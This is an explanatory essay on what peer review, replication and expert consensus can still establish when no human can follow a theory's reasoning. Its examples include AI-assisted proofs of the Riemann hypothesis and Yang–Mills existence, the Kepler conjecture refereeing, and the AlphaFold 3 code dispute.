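# Peer review, replication and consensus when no reviewer can reconstruct the theory

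## What it means that no reviewer can reconstruct a theory

Scientists ordinarily accept a new result after three checks: peer review, replication and expert consensus. In peer review, a few specialists who had no part in the work read a manuscript before publication and judge whether the evidence and reasoning support the conclusions. Their approval should mean that competent readers looked for flaws and found none serious enough to invalidate the argument. In replication, other researchers repeat the study, and a matching result should show that the original did not come from chance, a faulty instrument or one team's mistakes. Expert consensus is the agreement that forms, usually over years, among people who know a field well. It should mean that a claim has survived criticism from many directions, and outsiders rely on it because they cannot check the claim themselves. The Clay Mathematics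 Institute, which offers $1 million for each of seven famous problems, requires two of these checks. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, a solution must be published in a qualifying outlet, undergo at least two years of scrutiny and gain general acceptance among mathematicians.

Reviewers can do this work only if they can follow the reasoning, and experts who agree on a result usually rely on somebody having followed it. What do the checks still establish when nobody can? The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, raises this question. Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released the proof on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of code. Computers certified it in a day, but the mathematician James Maynard noted in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human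 yet fully understands it.

### Reconstruction and opacity

Reconstructing a theory means rebuilding the reasoning that leads from its grounds (axioms, data, accepted laws) to its claims, well enough to judge each step. People can state or apply a theory without being able to do this. An engineer may use the formula for the load at which a column buckles for a whole career without being able to derive it. That gap is harmless because the derivation is in textbooks and anyone with the training can work through it in an afternoon, but it becomes a problem when no one can reconstruct the theory.

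The philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computational science, defined this condition in 2004 and called it epistemic opacity. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, quote his 2009 wording: a process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if and only if X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". The relevant elements are those that bear on whether the result is justified, and Durán and Formanek read them as the steps of an argument for it. Opacity depends on the person and the time, since a proof that is opaque to a student in October may be clear to her by June. Humphreys therefore added a stricter notion. A process is essentially opaque to X if and only if it is "impossible, given the nature of X, for X to know all" of those elements, so that no amount of study would help. Without further qualification, "essentially opaque"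 means opaque to every human being because of human limits.

Few things are logically impossible, and there is no contradiction even in a person reading a thousand trillion steps. Durán and Formanek instead use "impossible" in a common-sense way, given that people have finite time, space and mental capacity. In that sense, most processes in computational science are essentially opaque. Durán and Formanek reject the sceptic's conclusion that nobody is justified in believing the results of these processes. They appeal to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it is usually right, whether or not the believer can explain the process.

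They also distinguish two ways a person can fail to know the steps. The person may lack access to them, as when a machine generates intermediate results and discards them, or may have every step on file but be unable to survey them, meaning to check them all in the time available. Someone who understands a processor's circuits can justify each step of a program that prints two words on a screen. With a full record of a week-long simulation, the same person would have access to every step but could not check them all in a lifetime.

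In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency and argues that a scientist can have any of them without the others. Functional transparency is knowing what algorithm a system carries out. Structural transparency is understanding how the code realises that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what the program did on a particular occasion, with its actual hardware and data. Creel also objects to Humphreys's remark that some models are opaque because they run too fast to follow. Any modern calculation runs too fast to follow, but people can examine a simple one after it finishes.

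### Four reasons why reconstruction fails

Creel sets aside opacity that comes from concealment because she is writing about systems that baffle even their skilled builders. Reviewers face both kinds of opacity. An argument may be too long to follow, use concepts no reader has, or come from a computation nobody can trace, or its author may withhold part of it.

Length is the easiest obstacle to measure. Alpöge's proof, printed out, would be far too long for any human to check, as he told Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Each line follows from others by fixed logical rules, so suppose, generously, that a trained reader could judge one line every ten seconds. Checking all 17 million lines would then take about 47,000 hours, or nearly 24 years of full-time work. A thousand readers could share the job and finish in about six days each, but none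 of them would have grasped the argument. Checking of this sort is better left to a program. A shorter argument would restore human understanding, and there may well be one, since Business Standard reports Alpöge's view that much of the material could prove unnecessary. Length is a property of a particular proof, and the same claim may have another proof that a person can survey.

Unfamiliar concepts are a different obstacle for reviewers, and mild cases are common. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* describes how the mathematician Peter Scholze turned in 2020 to specialists in computer-checked proof because nobody else knew his area well enough to confirm his argument. Half a year later they had established that it was correct. Scholze understood the concepts and could teach them, but the computational biologist Matthew Carter worries about results whose concepts no person has. Carter's *The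 Legibility Problem* suggests that AI systems may come to express their findings in terms that do not map onto human ones, much as quantum mechanics replaced solid particles with wave functions, only faster than people can adjust. Shortening such a theory would not help, and a machine check would help only in part, because readers who do not understand the terms of a conclusion do not know what the check has confirmed. They would need teaching and translation, and Carter wants institutions to build software for this. It is hard to say how widely the worry applies, since physicists did learn quantum mechanics, and Carter's closest existing example of thinking beyond human reach is the play of chess engines. He names no scientific result that people have tried and failed to learn.

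A computation can be untraceable even when its individual operations are familiar. Creel's leading example comes from the Large Hadron Collider, where detectors register 600 million particle collisions a second and software discards all but about 100. Physicists there considered handing the sorting to deep learning, in which a program adjusts a large array of numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. Such a program mostly multiplies and adds, but nobody could have reconstructed why it kept one collision and discarded another, and some physicists called the prospect "a nightmare". Climate models are also hard to trace because programmers join sub-models of clouds, oceans and ice with local fixes that make the whole run but have no basis in theory. After enough of these fixes, nobody can state what algorithm the model carries out. A printout of every operation would not supply the missing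 reasons. Researchers can look for one of Creel's kinds of partial transparency, or they can test the outputs against the world without explaining how the program produced them.

Withheld material is the one obstacle that an author can remove at will. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a heavily AI-assisted proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, whose conclusion is that a solution can break down in finite time with no outside force acting. The proof comes with a computer-checkable library of about 600,000 lines, but when the survey appeared, its numerical part was still unreleased and nobody had checked the proof independently. The remedy is to release the missing part, either publicly or to reviewers bound by confidentiality.

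A remedy does little if it addresses the wrong obstacle. Demanding disclosure from Alpöge would be pointless because his code is already public. If a laboratory published every number in a collision-sorting network, outsiders would have access to the network but would understand it no better than the laboratory's own staff do. Several obstacles can also occur together, so an author who releases a missing file may only reveal an argument too long to read.

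### Claim, theory and source

What reviewers lose by not reconstructing an argument depends on what the author wants them to accept, which may be a single claim. Carter's example is metformin, a diabetes drug that people have taken for over 70 years even though researchers still do not fully understand how it works. Doctors accept that it helps patients because a long chain of experiments, ending in clinical trials, supports that claim directly.

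Anyone who accepts a whole theory also accepts claims that nobody has yet drawn from it, including claims about cases unlike any already examined, and usually an account of why things happen as they do. Reasoning matters more here because it connects the tested cases to the untested ones. Success in particular cases supports a theory less than it seems to. For more than a thousand years, astronomers predicted the positions of planets tolerably well with a theory that wrongly put the Earth at the centre of the planetary system.

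Or people may accept the source, and with it whatever the source produces next. Carter points out that chess players already trust the strongest engines, even on moves that make no sense to them, because engines are plainly better than any human. That trust rests on an enormous number of games with definite results, played under fixed rules, so it doesn't justify believing the same program about chemistry. Similarly, one correct proof, however difficult, doesn't show that its author's next claim will be sound.

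### A result that carries its own check

Sometimes a claim is so easy to check that nobody needs to reconstruct how its author reached it. The Jacobian conjecture concerned polynomial maps, which take a point with several coordinates to another point using only sums and products. The Jacobian determinant of such a map is computed from its partial derivatives, and it is non-zero at any point near which the map is invertible. The conjecture was that a polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero constant everywhere must be invertible as a whole, with an inverse that is also polynomial.

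In July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample, found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable. The mathematician Terence Tao set it out on his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). With the coordinates written as x, y and z, and with u short for 1 + xy, the map sends a point (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
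- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A routine calculation shows that the map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. But the map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can check this by hand. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so u and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The first coordinate is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged extends the result to every higher dimension, but the two-dimensional case remains open.

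The map was hard to find. A determinant built from polynomials of degree seven can have degree as high as 18, and for it to be constant, some 1,300 coefficients must all be zero, which is far more conditions than there are coefficients to choose. Tao judged that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it. This difficulty did not affect its acceptance. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it with the proof-checking program Isabelle in an entry dated the day of the announcement. The explanation came more slowly, and Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, could explain which terms appear in the formulas but not their coefficients. Mathematicians accepted only that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions, and they did so without a theory of why and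 without trusting Claude.

The form of the claim made this possible. One bad map is enough to refute a statement about all maps, and a reader can inspect that map. The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about infinitely many zeros of a function. A calculation could have refuted it by finding one zero that violated it, but the hypothesis is true, so no such zero exists. Checking individual zeros could never prove it, however many were checked, so the proof had to be an argument covering all of them.

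### The superconductor example

Empirical theories usually make general claims as well, and they have no axioms from which a program could check them line by line. Suppose an author submits to a journal a theory of superconductivity ten million symbols long, together with a program. Anyone can enter a material's composition, and the program returns the temperature below which the material should superconduct, meaning that it carries electric current without resistance. No reader can follow the step from the theory to the prediction, and the author cannot explain it to the reviewers either.

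A reviewer could read the whole theory without understanding how anything in it determines a temperature, because it uses concepts that no reader has and the program performs a computation that nobody can follow. Length is a lesser difficulty. At 3,000 symbols to a page the theory fills about 3,300 pages, which a reviewer could finish within a year at ten pages a day. Reviewers have the full text, can run the program as often as they like and can record every operation it performs. In Creel's terms, they can have run transparency but lack functional transparency, because they cannot state the rule that takes a composition to a temperature.

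Some of what the author offers is still easy to test. If the program returns 90 kelvin (about −183 °C) for a certain compound, a laboratory can make the compound, cool it and measure its resistance without reading the theory. If the program turns out to be right about a hundred new compounds, that is evidence for the program, but it supports the theory only if the program computes what the theory implies, and nobody can follow that step. The program might instead have picked up regularities in published measurements, in which case the theory's ten million symbols could be false, or even meaningless, without affecting the predictions. A wrong prediction would be just as hard to interpret, because the laboratory could not tell whether the mistake was in the theory or the program.

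## Peer review when the argument cannot be followed

A journal editor usually asks two or three referees to read a manuscript and advise on publication. In *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues say this advice should cover whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, whether the methods meet the standards of the field and whether the work is original. Editors also want to know whether the result is important enough for their readers. A referee who cannot follow the argument can hardly make some of these judgements but can make others almost as well as usual.

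### What a referee can still judge

In the superconductor example, validity is the hardest criterion to judge, because no referee can decide whether the theory's ten million symbols imply the temperatures that the program returns. A referee could still find some faults without understanding the theory. YBa₂Cu₃O₇ and Y₂Ba₄Cu₆O₁₄ are two ways of writing the same composition, so the program should return the same temperature for both, and it should never return one below absolute zero. Two passages of the text might also contradict each other. Any such fault would count heavily against the submission, but finding none would be only weak evidence for the theory, because a false theory can be consistent and a program that had only picked up regularities in published data could pass all these tests.

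The method is easier to judge than the theory. A referee can ask which measurements the author used to build the theory, when the author stopped changing the program, how many earlier versions failed and whether the test compounds were already in the literature. The author can answer these questions from records. Missing records would be a good reason to reject the paper, whatever the merits of the theory.

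A referee could judge only part of the theory's novelty. The referee could easily compare the program's predictions with those of existing formulas and search the literature for the compounds it favours. But a theory in unfamiliar concepts might restate an old one without any reader recognising it. The old theory could even be the 1957 account by John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer, which explains ordinary superconductors by the pairing of electrons. For the same reason, nobody could tell whose earlier work the author ought to cite.

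Importance is the easiest of the four to judge. A dependable way to find materials that superconduct near room temperature would be valuable even if its origin were obscure. The referee can therefore report that the work is important if it is right, but the editor still has to find out elsewhere whether it is.

### How referees do with papers they can follow

Even when referees understand a paper, they miss most of its errors. In *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (2008), Sara Schroter and colleagues sent 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ three papers, each containing nine major and five minor planted errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper. Some reviewers then received training, either in a workshop or from a self-teaching package, but it made little difference, and the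 averages for the next two papers were 2.71 and 3.0. In an earlier experiment by Fiona Godlee and colleagues, reviewers noticed an average of two of eight planted weaknesses, and 16% noticed none, according to Porsdam Mann and colleagues.

Three referees catch more errors than one, but they can still miss many. If each had a 29% chance of catching a given error, independently of the others, all three would miss it about 36% of the time. Referees with the same training probably overlook the same things, so the real miss rate is likely higher.

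Referees also disagree with each other. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Lutz Bornmann, Rüdiger Mutz and Hans-Dieter Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average Cohen's kappa of 0.17. Kappa is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. If two referees each recommended half of all papers, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.17 would raise that to 58.5%. Some of this disagreement is harmless. An editor may deliberately choose one referee who knows the statistics and another who knows the disease, and they may raise different objections that are both right.

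NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent a tenth of its 2014 submissions to two independent committees. The committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) followed up these papers and found that scores correlated with later citations for the rejected papers but not for the accepted ones. It concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer et al., 2023) reported disagreement on 23% of them and estimated that about half of the accepted list would change if the conference repeated the review.

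In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Federico Bianchi and colleagues used an AI checker to look for objective mistakes that referees had missed in published machine-learning papers, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables. Human experts examined 316 of the mistakes it flagged and confirmed 263, most of them fairly minor.

Bias is a greater worry when reviewers cannot follow the argument. Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe a study of a computer science conference in which some reviewers could see who had written each paper. For those reviewers, the odds of recommending acceptance were 1.63 times as high for papers by famous authors and 2.10 times as high for papers by authors from prestigious companies. A reviewer who cannot assess the argument has little else to go on, so the names probably influence the decision more.

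Science has lived with fallible referees partly because authors are supposed to check their work before submitting it. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, point out that every publication system rests on this assumption. They set groups of AI agents to work on several areas of optimisation and physical science, supplied no ideas of their own, and within weeks had more notes, drafts and formal proofs than they could review in several months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. But an author who submits unchecked work is asking referees to do the author's check as well as their own, and the experiments with planted errors suggest that referees would do it badly.

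### Arguments that need no trust in the author

Mathematics ought to be the field least dependent on trust, since a proof contains its own evidence. In the Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said that the reader of a proof normally follows every line, decides whether to believe each one, and by the end "should have a deep understanding of why something is true".

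The philosopher Kenny Easwaran turned part of this ideal into a norm in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009). He calls a proof transferable if a competent expert would come to believe its conclusion just by considering its steps. He was answering another philosopher, Don Fallis, who saw no good reason for mathematicians to refuse probabilistic proofs. One such proof concerns whether a large odd number n is prime. If n is not prime, at least three quarters of the numbers below it will expose it in a short calculation. An author who picks 50 of them at random and finds that none exposes n can be very confident that n is prime, because a number that was not prime would survive with a probability of at most (1/4)⁵⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. Few long proofs in journals are as safe as that. Easwaran's case for refusing this one anyway runs roughly as follows:

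1. Any author may make a mistake or cheat, so mathematicians want other experts to be able to check a result without relying on the author.
2. Other experts can do this only if the published argument contains all the grounds for its conclusion.
3. A probabilistic proof leaves out one of its grounds. The reader sees 50 numbers that failed to expose n but cannot see that the author chose them at random, and a dishonest author could have hunted for numbers that would fail.
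4. Mathematicians therefore have a good reason to refuse probabilistic proofs, even when the author is right to be confident.

The third premise is the easiest to dispute, because a sceptical reader can pick 50 fresh numbers and repeat the calculation. Jeffrey Jackson replied in *Randomized Arguments Are Transferable* (2009) that such arguments do transfer on any suitable definition. A defender of the norm can say that the reader is convinced by their own experiment rather than by the author's text. That seems to fit the letter of the definition, but it weakens the case for the norm. The first premise mattered to mathematicians because they wanted a check that did not rely on the author, and the reader now has one. Similarly, the text of the superconductor theory cannot convince an expert, so the argument is not transferable, but any laboratory can still test the program.

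Actual refereeing is looser than the norm suggests. Line Edslev Andersen's *Acceptable Gaps in Mathematical Proofs* (2020), based on interviews with mathematicians about how they referee, reports that authors often omit steps on purpose and that refereeing limits only certain kinds of gap. Gaps do not violate Easwaran's norm as long as a competent reader could fill them. Reliance on reputation is harder to reconcile with the norm. In *Why and How Mathematicians Read Proofs* (2014), Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos and Keith Weber surveyed 118 mathematicians at leading American departments and found that they commonly read published proofs for insight rather than to check them, and that they considered the reputations of the author and the journal. Because the survey concerned work that had already passed review, it shows how much readers leave to referees but does not measure how much referees do.

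Even when experts check a proof, they do not always agree on whether it is valid. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013), Matthew Inglis and colleagues showed 109 research mathematicians a short argument in elementary calculus, and about a quarter judged it valid.

Mathematicians seem to make up for this by wanting several readers. Andersen, Hanne Andersen and Henrik Kragh Sørensen (2021), in *The Role of Testimony in Mathematics*, observe that many mathematicians will not build on a theorem they have not checked until several experts say they have checked it. They argue that this is sensible because experts with different backgrounds check in different ways, so each additional reader reduces the chance that an error survives. The norm of transferability makes this possible by guaranteeing that each new reader can work from the text without asking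 the author.

### Four years with the Kepler conjecture

Many experts worked together to referee a proof of the Kepler conjecture and could not finish. Johannes Kepler proposed in 1611 that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, which he completed with the help of his student Samuel Ferguson. It reduced the problem to showing that a function of about 150 variables never falls below a certain value, and split that task into some 5,000 configurations of spheres. Computers handled these by solving about 100,000 optimisation problems. Hales submitted around 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs, data and results.

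*Annals of Mathematics* appointed a panel of twelve referees, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth, to review Hales's proof. The panel worked for about four years. In 2003 Fejes Tóth reported that the referees were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all of the computer calculations. Robert MacPherson, the editor responsible, wrote to Hales that they would never be able to certify them because they had run out of energy.

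MacPherson also explained where the 99% came from. The referees had checked many local statements in the proof, some of which looked doubtful and took weeks to work through, and all of them had turned out to be correct. This is good evidence that Hales was a careful author, but much weaker evidence that his proof contained no error. If referees check 300 randomly chosen steps and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one step in a hundred is wrong. A proof of 10,000 steps could still contain dozens of mistakes, any one of which might be fatal. The panel knew far more than this calculation assumes, because its members understood the strategy and could concentrate on the places where it was most likely to fail. Even so, the 99% was an opinion about the whole proof, based on checking only parts of it.

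The journal published a paper on the proof in 2005. It also adopted a policy for computer-assisted proofs, under which referees review the human part in the traditional way and examine how the authors guarded against error in the computer part, but do not necessarily check that part line by line. Hales was dissatisfied with the verdict and organised a formal proof that a computer could check in full. He and his colleagues completed it in 2014.

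### A manuscript that people can read

By contrast, specialists can read Alessandro Masullo's manuscript on the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to a larger family of functions. Masullo worked on it for almost twelve years without AI. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*, his former doctoral adviser at Stanford, Brian Conrad, had been reading drafts and sending comments for months. The two planned to work for about another year and then have other specialists read the text before announcing anything. They dropped this plan on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge announced his computer-checked proof. A few hours later Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, put the 940-page draft on his blog and asked mathematicians to check it.

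About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in the argument, found with the help of various AI models. He gave no details and, according to *Гипотезу Римана попытались доказать дважды с публикациями в один день* (2026), declined to say even whether the strategy was correct.

The public record does not show that AI models found in hours what an expert had missed for months. Conrad was helping an author improve an unfinished draft, not refereeing it, and he may already have known about some of the problems. The draft had obvious holes. Rzeczpospolita found a note on page 522 in which Masullo reminded himself to state and prove the main theorems about the location of the zeros. In a news report quoted at length in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Masullo said that the paper was "in no way in a state that is fit for submission", while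 Conrad called the proof credible and without major gaps. Conrad's judgement is hard to reconcile with the note unless he meant the approach rather than the text. Releasing the draft also increased the number of readers, which may have done as much as the software to speed up the discovery of problems.

The manuscript has not been shown to work. Days after its release, Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reported that mathematicians were still working through it, and Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, still described it as incomplete, with gaps in its logic. But because the proof is readable, a reader who finds a problem can point to the page where it occurs, and Masullo can repair the step, find a way around it or concede that the approach fails. A wrong temperature from the superconductor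 program would not show its author where the theory went wrong.

### Work that only a chosen panel can read

Anyone can check a published proof for errors. Sometimes, though, an author shows a proof only to selected experts, and everyone else sees only their verdict. OpenAI did this with its proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe electromagnetism and the strong and weak nuclear forces. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize for showing that a quantum version of the theory rigorously exists and has a mass gap, meaning it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved existence. The company published its new results in mathematics and computer science, but Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that it left the release of the physics material to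 the group examining it.

OpenAI had asked the Nobel laureate David Gross to form this group, and Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026) reports that Gross recruited Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov as the other members. They received a 1,147-page proof in ordinary mathematical prose and a formal version for a computer to check. On 10 November they said they were satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they had checked that the formal version corresponded to the problem, and they published its roughly one million lines of code. They did not publish the 1,147-page proof, which they did "not claim to fully understand".

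The five physicists reached their verdict without following the proof. They relied on a computer's check of the steps and their own judgement that the formal theorem stated what OpenAI claimed. This judgement was the hard part. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) disclosed in a statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that the theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. They had to devise stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work behind the construction. Mint traces the proof to techniques that the mathematical physicist Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s.

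The panel saw these findings as a reason for a short, fixed delay, so that a result can appear with an account of what it does and does not establish. It compared this delay to the few days that preprint moderators hold new submissions. The comparison is weak because OpenAI had already announced the result. A commenter on *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a post on the mathematical physicist Peter Woit's blog, objected that moderators do not publish the titles and abstracts of extraordinary papers while withholding the papers themselves. Woit noted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) that AGMAI, a group of mathematicians that advises AI companies without taking payment from them, had also called for immediate release.

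Once outsiders had the code, they could criticize the result itself, as Woit did in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* the day after the panel published the code. He argued that OpenAI had proved only a weak form of existence. Such a proof approximates a theory on finer and finer grids and shows that some sequence of the approximations approaches a limit, but it shows little about that limit. Woit quoted the official description of the prize problem, which excludes such a proof unless its author also establishes the limit's properties by other means. Jaffe, a panel member, wrote that description with Edward Witten, who nevertheless told Mint that the proof was a "very important milestone". The two views are compatible, because a milestone need not satisfy the terms of a prize. But readers who had only the panel's approval could not have known that there was anything to dispute.

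The panel has since conceded that the same group should not both set and apply the policy on delays. On 25 November it released all the remaining material, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems it already knew of. The material covers two more theories, one of the strong force and one that OpenAI described as a unified completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics. Woit rejects that description because the theory lacks the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass in the Standard Model. He also found assessments of both theories among the panel's published files, but he describes those assessments as highly incomplete.

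A panel may have a better reason for secrecy when publication could do harm. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. They had informed the US government beforehand, and they withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it affected algorithms now in use.

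This confirmation gives outsiders stronger evidence than the companies' word alone, because the agency employs cryptographers and would embarrass itself by endorsing a false alarm. But it is only partly independent, since the agency relied on a briefing from the US. Both companies have also brought forward their move to newer encryption standards, which they say the weaknesses do not affect, to the first half of 2027. They would have little reason to do this if they doubted the result. The public still does not know which systems are at risk or how much easier an attack has become.

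A secret method can sometimes be tested without anyone revealing it. If the companies claimed to be able to read messages encrypted with a certain algorithm, a sceptic could encrypt a random sentence and ask them to decrypt it. If its author refused to hand over the code, referees could test the superconductor program in a similar way, by sending compositions and comparing its predictions with measurements of the compounds. But this kind of test doesn't work for a weakness that is real and important but not yet practical to exploit. For example, cutting the work of breaking a cipher from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹⁰⁰ would alarm cryptographers, even though 2¹⁰⁰ steps would still be too many for anyone to carry out. The two companies say that there is no immediate threat to the public. If that is because their attacks are still impractical, a challenge could not confirm them, and somebody would have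 to read the argument to check it.

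## Replication when the theory cannot be understood

A laboratory can repeat a measurement without following the reasoning behind it, so replication may offer a way to check a theory that no referee can understand. How well it works depends on what researchers repeat. In computational reproduction, they rerun the original code on the original data. In a direct replication, they collect new data, following the original procedure in every respect thought to matter. In a conceptual replication, they test the same hypothesis by a different procedure.

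### How much theory each kind of replication needs

In the superconductor example, anyone with a copy of the program can run it on the author's list of compositions and check whether it gives the published temperatures, without knowing the theory. This check can expose a mistyped table or a number that the author adjusted by hand, but it cannot show that any compound superconducts, because a faulty program will give the same wrong answers each time.

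A direct replication requires a protocol, which a technician can follow without knowing why it works. Suppose the author made one of the listed compounds, a copper oxide, and measured a superconducting transition at 90 kelvin. Another laboratory needs to know which powders to mix, how hot to bake them and how long to leave them in oxygen, because some copper oxides stop superconducting when they lose too much oxygen.

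A conceptual replication usually takes an understanding of the theory, because someone has to derive a new test from it. Nobody can do that with ten million symbols that nobody understands. By contrast, the 1957 theory of superconductivity by Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer holds that vibrations of a crystal's atoms draw electrons into pairs. Heavier atoms vibrate more slowly, so a physicist who understands the theory can work out that replacing a metal's atoms with a heavier isotope should lower its transition temperature, which should be proportional to one over the square root of the atomic mass. Atoms 2% heavier should lower it by about 1%.

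Single predictions are an exception. A laboratory could confirm the 90 kelvin transition by checking that the cooled compound expels a magnetic field, as superconductors do, instead of measuring its resistance. This different procedure relies on what physicists already know about superconductors, so it supports the predicted temperature without testing the theory's explanation for it.

### AlphaFold 3 and the missing code

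Even the least demanding kind of replication requires the author to share the code. In May 2024 *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins and the molecules that bind to them, including drugs. The paper described the method at length and included pseudocode, an informal outline of the algorithm, but not the code. DeepMind instead offered a website where researchers could request a limited number of predictions, ten a day at first, for a restricted set of small molecules.

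More than a thousand scientists signed a letter protesting that users could not submit new drug-like molecules to the website, so nobody outside the company could test one of the paper's central claims. Roland Dunbrack, one of the letter's organisers, had refereed the paper and asked for the code without getting it. *Nature* normally expects authors to share code, but its editors defended the exception, arguing that journals should engage with private companies because those companies fund so much research. In November 2024 DeepMind released the code and let academics apply for the trained model's numerical weights.

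From the manuscript, referees could judge whether the design made sense and whether the rival programs used for comparison and the reported tests were suitable. They could not confirm that the program produced the reported scores, run it on molecules they chose or search for cases where it fails. By the time the code appeared, several companies, including Baidu and Chai Discovery, had trained similar programs from the published description. Their success showed that the description was good enough to build from, which referees could only have guessed.

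Now that AlphaFold 3's code has been released, academics can reproduce its results exactly, but they still do not know why it predicts one structure rather than another. According to *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, biologists know of no general principle that explains how proteins fold, so they have no theory against which to compare the program's predictions.

Missing materials are common in ordinary research too. SCORE, a project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, involved 865 researchers and examined social and behavioural science papers published from 2009 to 2018. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. When researchers reran the analyses of 143 papers, they reproduced the published result at least approximately for 74% and precisely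 for 54%. The precise figure was 77% where the authors had shared both data and code, and 11% where researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

### Does replication presuppose theory?

Rerunning code only tests the calculation, so evidence about the world has to come from new measurements. Some philosophers and scientists doubt that anyone can repeat a measurement properly without understanding the theory behind it. Their reasoning, put in its strongest form, goes like this:

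1. No two experiments are the same in every respect. They happen at different times, and usually with different samples, instruments and people.
2. One experiment therefore replicates another only if the differences between them do not matter to the claim.
3. The theory behind the claim determines which differences matter.
4. So a person who cannot understand the theory cannot tell whether one experiment replicates another.

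Tyner and colleagues give an example in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), SCORE's study of replication with new data. Suppose an American study of political behaviour in 2009 showed its participants material about President Obama. Should a replication today use Obama, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country? The answer depends on whether the original claim was about Obama, sitting presidents or national leaders in general. Nosek and Errington (2020) argue more generally in *What is replication?* that calling a study a replication is a "theoretical commitment". On their definition, a study is a replication only if a success would raise confidence in the original claim and a failure would lower it.

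The weak point of the argument is the premise that people need the theory behind a claim to judge which differences matter. Often they can use other knowledge. Chemists know that oxygen content and purity affect a copper oxide and that the colour of the laboratory walls does not, even without a theory of why the material superconducts. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller reported a material that superconducts at 35 kelvin, which contradicted the accepted theory. Laboratories around the world soon replicated the effect, and the two won a Nobel Prize the following year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results*, no theory yet explains their finding adequately.

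Researchers who lack relevant knowledge can still copy every detail of the original procedure. Nosek and Errington think replications usually follow the original so closely because scientists lack a theory precise enough to specify what they can change. They regard a successful replication by a different method as a milestone in a field's understanding.

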